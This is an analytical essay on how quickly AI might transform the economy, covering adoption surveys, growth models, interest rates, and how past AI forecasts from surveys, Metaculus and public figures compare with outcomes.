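Estimates of AI adoption differ widely between surveys of firms and surveys of individuals. Allen reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) that about 18% of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The share of firms using AI had grown by 68% in the year to September.

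Most of this use is light. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, finds that most firms use AI sparingly or not at all. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimates that in mid-2026 AI was relevant to about 14% of the tasks in the US economy, and that people used it about a tenth of the times they did those tasks. By that estimate, AI had a part in only about 1.4% of the country's work.

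The paper describes three possible futures, called modest, substantial and extreme, in which adoption follows an S-shaped curve at different speeds. It stops at 2030, but one can extend the curves to see when AI would be doing most of the work it is able to do:

| Scenario | Share of suitable work done with AI in 2030 | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 60% | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 |
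| Substantial | 40% | Late 2030 | Early 2035 |
| Modest | 20% | End of 2035 | Mid-2045 |

In the modest scenario, people would still be doing about a third of the suitable work without AI at the start of 2039. In the other two, adoption would be nearly complete by then. Slow adoption alone would therefore delay the transformation until the late 2030s only if AI spread about as slowly as in the modest scenario.

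Even after firms adopt a technology, the large gains often come only once they reorganise. The usual example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, but that often required a new building.

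A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory with one large motor. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US executives, found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives thought AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

Offices will probably adopt AI in less than the forty years it took factories to become half electrified after the first power stations opened. Factory owners had to scrap working steam engines. Most firms that adopt AI rent it from a provider, according to an account of the same survey published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. These firms also get each improvement without buying new equipment.

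The economy still needs complementary investments before it can use AI fully, and large sums are going into some of them. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that building data centres and their power supply will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.6% of US output a year, a larger share than the country spent on past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications.

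By contrast, US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%, the Harvard economist Jason Furman reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Spending on factory construction fell 22% in a year, after adjusting for costs. If companies expected AI to let them produce far more physical goods by the early 2030s, they would presumably be building more factories.

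Regulation and safety concerns slow adoption most in fields where mistakes are dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the use of AI in these fields lags decades behind its invention. One of its examples is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) explains that such tools often fail in real hospitals, and that self-driving cars took much longer than expected because so many unusual things happen on roads.

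Physical work is likely to change last, because it needs machines as well as software. An AI company can give a million customers a better accountant overnight, but somebody has to build robots before it can supply a million plumbers.

These stages overlap, so their lengths can't be added up to get a date. A law firm might finish reorganising in 2032 while hospitals are still waiting for trial results and builders are waiting for robots. Economic growth depends on how much the slow parts of the economy hold back the fast ones.

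### Why the slowest tasks limit growth

Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, more of one kind of work does little to make up for a shortage of another. Building a house takes both drawings and bricklaying, for example, and extra drawings can't make up for a lack of bricklayers. Korinek and colleagues use a value of 0.5, though published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

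At 0.5, if workers stay in the tasks they do now, total output as a multiple of today's is:

Y = 1 / (s/A + 1 − s)

Here *s* is the share of tasks, by cost, that AI improves, and *A* is how many times as productive those tasks become. The same formula gives the overall speedup of a journey when only part of the route gets faster. If AI makes half of all tasks ten times as productive, the denominator is 0.5/10 + 0.5, or 0.55, and output rises to about 1.8 times its original level.

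Even if AI improves half of tasks without limit, the other half stays as slow as before, so output only doubles. Spread over ten years, that is about 7% growth a year from AI. If AI improves 90% of tasks without limit, output rises tenfold, or about 26% a year over ten years. Extending AI from half of tasks to 90% therefore raises output far more than improving it further on the first half.

The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because people don't stay in jobs that AI has taken over. If they can move freely to the tasks that still need them, the same elasticity gives a different result:

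Y = 1 / (s/√A + 1 − s)²

When AI takes over half of all tasks completely, twice as many people are available for the rest, which doubles output a second time. The two formulas give these multiples of today's output:

| Productivity gain on AI's tasks | Half of tasks, workers stay | Half of tasks, workers move | 90% of tasks, workers stay | 90% of tasks, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
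| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 28 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |

The truth is probably between the two, and closer to the first in the early years, because an unemployed accountant, for example, can't retrain as an electrician in a month.

Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires growth of 20–30% a year. Ten years at 20% would multiply output 6.2-fold. Even with unlimited productivity, AI would have to automate 84% of tasks to produce that increase if displaced workers couldn't move to the remaining tasks, or 60% if they could move freely. Management, professional, sales and office jobs employ about 62% of US workers. AI confined to a computer could therefore only just produce a decade of 20% growth, and only if it took over nearly all of that work and everyone it displaced quickly found other useful work. Capable robots would make that growth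 much easier to reach.

Both formulas treat the list of tasks as fixed, which makes them less reliable over long periods, because people redesign products to avoid whatever has become expensive. An engineering firm might replace most of its physical tests with simulations, and a shop might do without a building. If such changes are easy, the elasticity is higher than 0.5 and slow tasks hold the economy back less. The formulas also leave out the extra machines and buildings that a richer economy can afford.

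### Growth forecasts from 2.5% to 15%

Most economists expect growth far below 20%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast average US growth over two five-year periods, first based on their overall view of the future and then assuming that AI progresses rapidly until 2030. In the rapid scenario, which is much like the one in the LEAP survey, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

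The median forecasts were:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The paper summarises the experts' long-run growth forecast under rapid AI progress as around 4%. This is far below Cotra's threshold, even though it covers a period 15 to 20 years after AI has overtaken people at most tasks. However, the median economist thought that if AI progressed rapidly, there was a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert thought there was a 10% chance of growth above 9.3%.

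The economists expected growth to stay modest even though, on average, they gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario and a 47% chance to a moderate one, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. The reason they gave most often was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

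Korinek and colleagues get much higher numbers in their extreme scenario. By the start of 2030, AI does 30% of all tasks in the US economy, including about half of cognitive work, and more than doubles productivity on those tasks. Output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, after growing 15.4% in the previous year. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of tasks and growth reaches 5.4%. In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of tasks and growth is 2.4%, only slightly above the 2% expected without AI.

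The 3.3% and 15.4% figures differ partly because they cover different periods. Karger and colleagues asked for average growth over five years, while 15.4% is growth in the scenario's last year, when adoption is fastest. Over the same five years, growth in the extreme scenario averages about 8%.

The rest comes mainly from four assumptions:

- **Adoption.** In the extreme scenario, the share of work done with AI rises from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years, about 21-fold. The economists think such changes usually take decades.
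- **Investment.** The model assumes that companies can raise a lot of money for computers and other equipment without having to pay investors much more for it. If investors respond less readily, the gain in output by 2030 falls from 32% to 21%. If money is available without limit at today's rate of return, the gain rises to 43%.
- **Other obstacles.** Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, points out that the scenarios leave out recessions, financial turmoil and political opposition. The economists' forecasts are supposed to include everything.
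- **Probability.** Karger and colleagues asked what people expect. Korinek and colleagues show what would follow from certain assumptions, and give no probability that those assumptions are true.

In other respects the extreme scenario is cautious. It leaves out robots and includes only a small effect from faster research, which adds 0.6% to the economy's stock of useful ideas by 2030. The authors say this estimate is probably too low because the model omits some of the ways AI research and automation could reinforce each other. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says recursively self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario.

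The 15.4% growth rate also couldn't continue for long without robots. By the simple formula, AI taking over all cognitive work would raise output 2.7-fold if workers stayed in their tasks and 7-fold if they switched to other tasks. At 15% a year, the economy would use up those gains in seven to fourteen years.

The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is hard to accept. It implies that the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. (The total effect of AI would be somewhat larger, because the overall forecast already includes some benefit from it.) A 25% gain corresponds to AI taking over a fifth of all tasks in the first formula and about a tenth in the second. Yet in this scenario AI is better than people at *most* tasks and just as cheap and reliable. The gain would be that small only if employers left most of that ability unused for twenty years or AI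 did a lot of economic damage. Some respondents did mention mass unemployment and social unrest.

Perhaps many respondents picked a number that looked high by recent standards without working out what the scenario implied. The sample is also small. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The final sample had 69 economists, two of them from the group classed as well known.

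Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts for 2050 differed mainly because they disagreed about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. At the optimistic end, Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who estimate a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

The extreme scenario's effect on workers could be enough to make it count as transformative. In it, 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030, and workers' share of national income has fallen from 60% to 45%.

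### Whether institutions set the pace

The best-known argument for a slow transformation is that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, even though they call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly.

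Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases within a few years. A sceptic might answer that AI can speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues agree that the trials cause the delay, but they also want to know whether trials could be faster, perhaps with more testing on computers or a different kind of regulator.

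This makes their position less of a forecast than it appears. If institutions determine how fast the economy changes, the date depends on how willing governments and professions are to change, and they sometimes change quickly. In 2020, regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after human trials began. But institutions can also hold back a technology that works. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

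People who expect a faster transformation reply that AI can change the economy before old institutions reform. An insurance company with 10,000 employees might need ten years to reorganise, but a new company could use AI workers from the start, offer lower prices and take the old company's customers. Similarly, when factories adopted electricity, it was easier to design a new one around electric motors than to rebuild an old one. AI workers could also help with the slow steps by preparing permit applications, designing power stations and managing their construction.

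This reply is convincing for software, accounting, design and other services that customers can buy from anyone. It is weaker where the law requires a licensed person or where the delay is physical. Finding out whether a treatment is safe after three years takes three years, however capable the AI that designed it. A country that dropped its licensing and safety-testing requirements might move ahead of the others, but it would also have the first disasters.

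For physical work, the reply depends on how fast robots can build more robots. Suppose that at the end of 2030 the world has a million robots good enough to do most physical jobs, and that it needs a billion to transform the economy. That requires a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings:

| Time for the number of robots to double | A billion robots by |
|---|---|
| 6 months | End of 2035 |
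| 1 year | End of 2040 |
| 2 years | End of 2050 |

Both starting numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how a date near 2039 could follow from AI that is very capable by 2030. That date requires a doubling time of about ten months, which would be extraordinarily fast for heavy manufacturing and is probably possible only if AI and robots do much of the work. Without their help, the same increase might take until mid-century.

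Together, the arguments suggest that AI could change office work within three to six years of being able to do it, and that physical work would take longer. A total delay of five to ten years before growth accelerates dramatically seems more plausible than one year or forty. This range is a judgement, and it would be too long if robots prove easy to make or if mass unemployment among office workers counts as a transformation.

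### AI's effect on the economy so far

The effects that economists can measure today come mostly from building AI, not from using it. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual US economy with one in which companies hadn't sharply increased their data centre spending from mid-2024. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of output but had raised output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Buying a foreign chip adds the same amount to US investment and to imports, and the two cancel out in the calculation of output.

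Rising share prices have had a similar effect, because people who feel richer spend more. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the US stock market since ChatGPT appeared. Furman estimates that the AI boom has raised output by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points, including the effect of higher share prices. If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, then according to the model, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year, which is well short of a recession.

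These figures leave out any increase in what workers can produce with AI, which is what would eventually transform the economy. Furman thinks a small increase has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find only a small effect on productivity and think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

We can't infer much about 2035 from small effects in 2026. If AI is used in only 1.4% of work and makes that work about 40% more productive, the total gain should be roughly half a percent, which is easy to miss in national statistics. The extreme and modest scenarios would look almost the same now, because nearly all the difference between them in the model appears after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show which path the economy is on, according to Brown.

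Better models may also matter less for the economy than their benchmark scores suggest. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), Furman compares the leading laboratories to companies that build ever faster cars. A car that can do 500 miles an hour is useful to a racing driver, but for most people it is no better than one that does 100. He thinks how people use AI in their jobs will matter much more for the economy than who has the best model. The comparison works for tasks that AI can already do well, but not for jobs that current models can't do at all, where a better model could make AI useful for the first time.

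### What interest rates imply

If investors expected explosive economic growth soon, interest rates should rise, as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend now, which pushes rates up. This should affect even government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

A standard formula describes the relationship:

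r = ρ + θg

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their own consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 1.5% a year gives a real interest rate of 2.5%, and growth of 20% a year gives 21%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that real interest rates should rise even if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they would see no point in saving. In a forum post at the start of that year, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

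When the post was written, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5% a year above inflation. In 2025 they paid about 2.5%. That is still far below 21%, but the comparison is misleading because nobody is certain that AI will arrive, and growth until then would be normal.

To see how much this matters, suppose that growth either stays at 1.5% forever or jumps to 20% at the start of 2039. An investor buys a 30-year bond at the end of 2026. With the same values of *ρ* and *θ* as before, the yield depends on the chance of the jump:

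| Chance of 20% growth from 2039 | Yield on a 30-year bond, after inflation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 13.6% |

Even a 50% chance adds only about two percentage points. The bond pays the same amount in either future, but its owner values the money much more if growth stays normal. So investors who see a 50% chance that AI will make them rich will still pay a good price for a bond that protects them if it doesn't.

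The rise of one percentage point between 2023 and 2025 is about what we would see if investors had raised the probability they gave this future from zero to roughly a quarter. But it could have other causes. Governments have been borrowing heavily, and central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation. Furman explains that the AI boom also pushes rates up even if nobody expects explosive growth, because spending on data centres adds to demand in an economy that already has nearly full employment and inflation above the Federal Reserve's target.

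Interest rates might also stay low even if investors did expect transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth means more of the goods people already have, extra money becomes less useful. If it brings something new and expensive that people badly want, such as a treatment for ageing, they might save more to afford it.

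Many people also might not expect to share in the growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and nearly all the gains go to the owners of capital. An office worker who expects that future has a good reason to save as much as possible, which would push interest rates down. The return on capital in the model rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%, but Korinek and colleagues note that the model doesn't yet include the link between growth and interest rates, which could raise the return substantially.

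Finally, it is hard to make money by correcting bond prices. An investor who is sure that growth will explode in 2039 can bet against long-term bonds, but might lose money for a decade before the growth arrives, and clients rarely wait that long. If AI kills everyone, the bet never pays. Bond prices are therefore decent evidence that most investors don't consider explosive growth by 2039 nearly certain, but we can't use them to tell whether investors put the chance at 10% or 30%.

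## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Nobody can score a 2039 forecast yet, but the people who make such forecasts have also made many shorter-term ones, some of which can now be checked. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and nearly all have underestimated how much revenue it would generate. Predictions that AI would quickly upend work or society have mostly been too early.

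### Eighteen months of scores

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predict something in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18.

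These are some of the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
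| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | $38 billion in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters but still didn't expect AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Only Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for all the frontier companies for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

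Todd chose which forecasts to score, so his account is worth checking against figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the surveys. He writes that most people expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI reached it in April. The institute gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's result for Mythos, published on 8 May, beat only the public's median, though panelists were still answering the survey when it came out.

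The Institute's 2022 tournament covers a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved. For four AI results, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
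| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This supports Todd's ranking of the two groups. It also shows that both groups expected far more progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than there was, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

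Over all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend, nor did the median of all their forecasts. This is some evidence for methods that extend trends, such as METR's time horizons, at least for a few years ahead. The formula did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

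People who follow AI closely have been better at forecasting its test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and too high on a programming test (88% against 80.9%). But they forecast only $16 billion in annualised revenue for AI companies, which reached $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reports on Planned Obsolescence having been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and having predicted only $17 billion in revenue.

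Half of the 421 expected HLMI by 2030, and their forecasts for 2025 were no more accurate than those of people who expected it later. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Short-term accuracy therefore can't show who is right about 2039, since someone can predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about what high scores lead to.

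### The miss in mathematics

In December 2024, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

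Their forecast had also been moving the wrong way. In the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous maths problem, which gives 2050. A year later, that date had moved four years later, to 2054, while the date for HLMI had moved five years earlier, to 2042. Respondents as a group now expected machines to beat people at every task twelve years before AI solved the problem. Both forecasts could be right, since a problem might take even a superhuman mathematician a decade to solve, but I doubt many respondents had this in mind.

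Few other forecasters did well either. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. Cotra was about 80% confident that, by the end of 2026, AI wouldn't be able to write from scratch a paper worthy of a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035. One exception was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who made a forecast in July 2025 that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

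If a problem has the same chance of being solved every year and a 50% chance of being solved within 30 years, its chance of being solved within two years is about 4.5%. A miss of this size isn't astonishing on its own, particularly as AI Impacts asked about dozens of milestones and this is the worst result. But it fits with the misses on FrontierMath and the Olympiad.

Earlier surveys suggest a reason. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 researchers looked excellent, with six milestones arriving earlier than they had predicted and six later. Of the milestones in the 2022 survey, nine came earlier than predicted and none later. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. They expected that in 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series, but an AI had already beaten a champion in 2019. They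 also predicted that five things would take four to ten years, and ChatGPT could do them three months later.

Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current year is, such as five to ten years for something fairly hard and 50 for something very hard. Platt's law, an old joke among forecasters, is that transformative AI is always 30 years away. The forecast of 30 years for a Millennium problem may have reflected little more than a sense that the problem was very hard.

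All these misses concern work that a computer or an examiner can check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI's intelligence doesn't extend much beyond fields like maths and coding. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The mathematics miss is therefore a strong reason to expect AI to do checkable work earlier than forecast, but a much weaker reason to expect it to transform society earlier.

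### Predictions that came too early

Famous people have often made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one had come true, Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.
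- Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The 20% success rate isn't a fair estimate of these people's accuracy, because the site has no named author and deliberately picks the loudest predictions. Amodei's and Altman's forecasts may also have been a year or two early rather than completely wrong, which would fit Todd's correction.

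Older forecasts were much further off. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) records that in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Because the archive collects only failures, it can't show how often early dates turn out wrong, but it does show that experts have made this mistake. Unlike today's forecasters, however, Simon and Minsky had no record of steady improvement to extrapolate from.

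### Are forecasters too slow on AI and too fast on society?

The record suggests that forecasts underestimate how fast AI's abilities improve. How well they predict AI's effects on society depends on what one measures. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and they were right. People who expected more visible change were too early. The 421 forecasters thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. In August 2026, Altman admitted that he had expected much faster disruption after GPT-4. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*. He attributed the error to the economy's inertia.

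An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament with prize money. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that those who said AI would improve very fast have clearly been right, which makes the lack of growth, job losses and radical change in daily life more puzzling.

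The main exception is AI revenue, which has grown much faster than almost anyone expected. Customers presumably wouldn't pay for AI if it were useless. But $100 billion a year is still small next to the US economy, so revenue can grow a great deal before it changes national statistics.

The correct forecast of little economic effect is also less impressive than it seems, because a forecaster would have predicted much the same for 2026 whether they expected a transformation in 2032 or in 2060.

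The two kinds of error, expecting AI to improve too slowly and society to change too quickly, may partly cancel. Suppose a forecast of transformative AI in mid-2039 allows six and a half years for AI to become able to do the necessary work and another six for society to change. If AI needs only two thirds of the expected time, the date moves to spring 2037. If society also takes nine years instead of six, the date becomes spring 2040. So forecasters' poor record on AI's abilities is a reason to expect powerful AI earlier than they say, but it changes the expected date for a transformed society much less.

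### How the Metaculus AGI dates have moved

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one asks for a single system that can do such things as answer the maths questions on a US college entrance exam and explore a difficult video game. The main question is the one with the two-hour Turing test and the model Ferrari. The early readings come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*:

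| Date of reading | Median, easier question | Median, main question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| Late February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| Mid-March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Later in 2026 | – | November 2030 |

The forecast date moved less steadily than the table suggests. According to Alexander, forecasters on the easier question cut about 20 years from the date after GPT-3 came out in 2020, then added 15 back for no obvious reason. The date fell fastest in April and May 2022, when Google and DeepMind published papers on two new models, PaLM and Gato. PaLM used much the same technique as GPT-3 with more computing power, and it improved about as much as researchers had predicted. The release of ChatGPT later that year hardly changed the date.

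The 2023 median for the easier question has now passed. AI Forecast Ledger still listed "weakly general AI" as pending in September 2026, so the crowd's forecast was apparently too early. The error may have more to do with the question's odd collection of tests than with AI.

Nearly all the change in the main question's median happened between 2022 and 2023, when it became about 26 years earlier. Since then it has moved 20 months later and then 31 months earlier, a net change of less than a year. The question on transformative AI opened after the 2022–2023 shift, and its median shows no trend towards earlier dates.

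### Does a run of revisions mean the date is still too late?

Because the forecast dates have been falling, many people expect them to keep falling and conclude that forecasters should move to an earlier date now. The argument starts from the sound principle that a well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision.

Forecasters should expect their revisions to average zero, though any one revision can be large. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving before 2040, and thinks next year's models have a 30% chance of being impressive and a 70% chance of being ordinary. If impressive models would raise the forecast to 61%, ordinary ones should lower it to 31%, because 0.3 × 61% + 0.7 × 31% = 40%. If the average were 50%, the forecaster would already expect to end up at 50% on average and should raise the forecast to 50% today.

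The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to a median, which moves later as time passes without the event happening. A median that has stayed near 2031 since 2023 therefore reflects some news in favour of earlier AGI.

A run of revisions in one direction isn't enough to show that forecasters are biased. The AI Impacts median for HLMI has moved earlier three times in a row, but if each move were equally likely to be earlier or later, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. In the example above, the forecaster has a 34% chance of lowering the forecast three years running if the odds of ordinary models stay the same each year.

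Extending the trend in revisions also gives silly results. If the expected wait for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys kept falling at its average rate since 2016, it would reach zero in early 2030. Researchers changed their minds quickly, but that doesn't mean machines will do every task by then.

The best reply to the argument is that most of the drift may come from one surprise. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers learned that language models keep improving as developers make them larger. AI Impacts' respondents, Metaculus forecasters and Cotra all moved their dates earlier in response. If their revisions share this cause, they are closer to one error than to three. A forecaster who has fully accounted for it has no reason to expect another revision of the same size.

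I think this explains most of the drift, but not the misses of 2025 and 2026. Forecasters knew about ChatGPT by then, yet most still underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and programming and how fast its revenue would grow. Todd attributes this to doubt that the faster trend since 2024 would last. The faster trend may have been a second surprise, or forecasters may habitually expect progress to return to normal.

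Alexander argues against correcting other people's forecasts for bias, because each side of the debate tends to assume that only the other is biased, and because adjusting a forecast replaces hundreds of people's thinking with a guess. This objection was stronger in 2023, when few forecasts had been scored. Scores now show that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions, and it would be strange to ignore that.

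The size of the correction should depend on the forecast. It makes sense to move superforecasters' and surveyed researchers' dates for AI's abilities earlier, perhaps by several years. There is less reason to move the Metaculus AGI date, which has changed little overall since 2023, and even less to move the 2039 date, which also depends on how fast society changes.

### Planning for a range of dates

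The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that arguing about the right median is mostly a mistake. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, he argues that people should have neither short nor long timelines but broad ones. Well-informed people from different fields disagree by decades, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly all of those who disagree are wrong. Many of the experts are also very unsure themselves. Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks:

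| US presidential term | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Kokotajlo is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, but this forecast gave a nearly one in four chance to dates after January 2037. He and the rest of the AI Futures Project have since moved their forecasts earlier. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood the forecast would say the forecaster had no idea when the event would happen, and that this summary would be less misleading than quoting the median of 2030.

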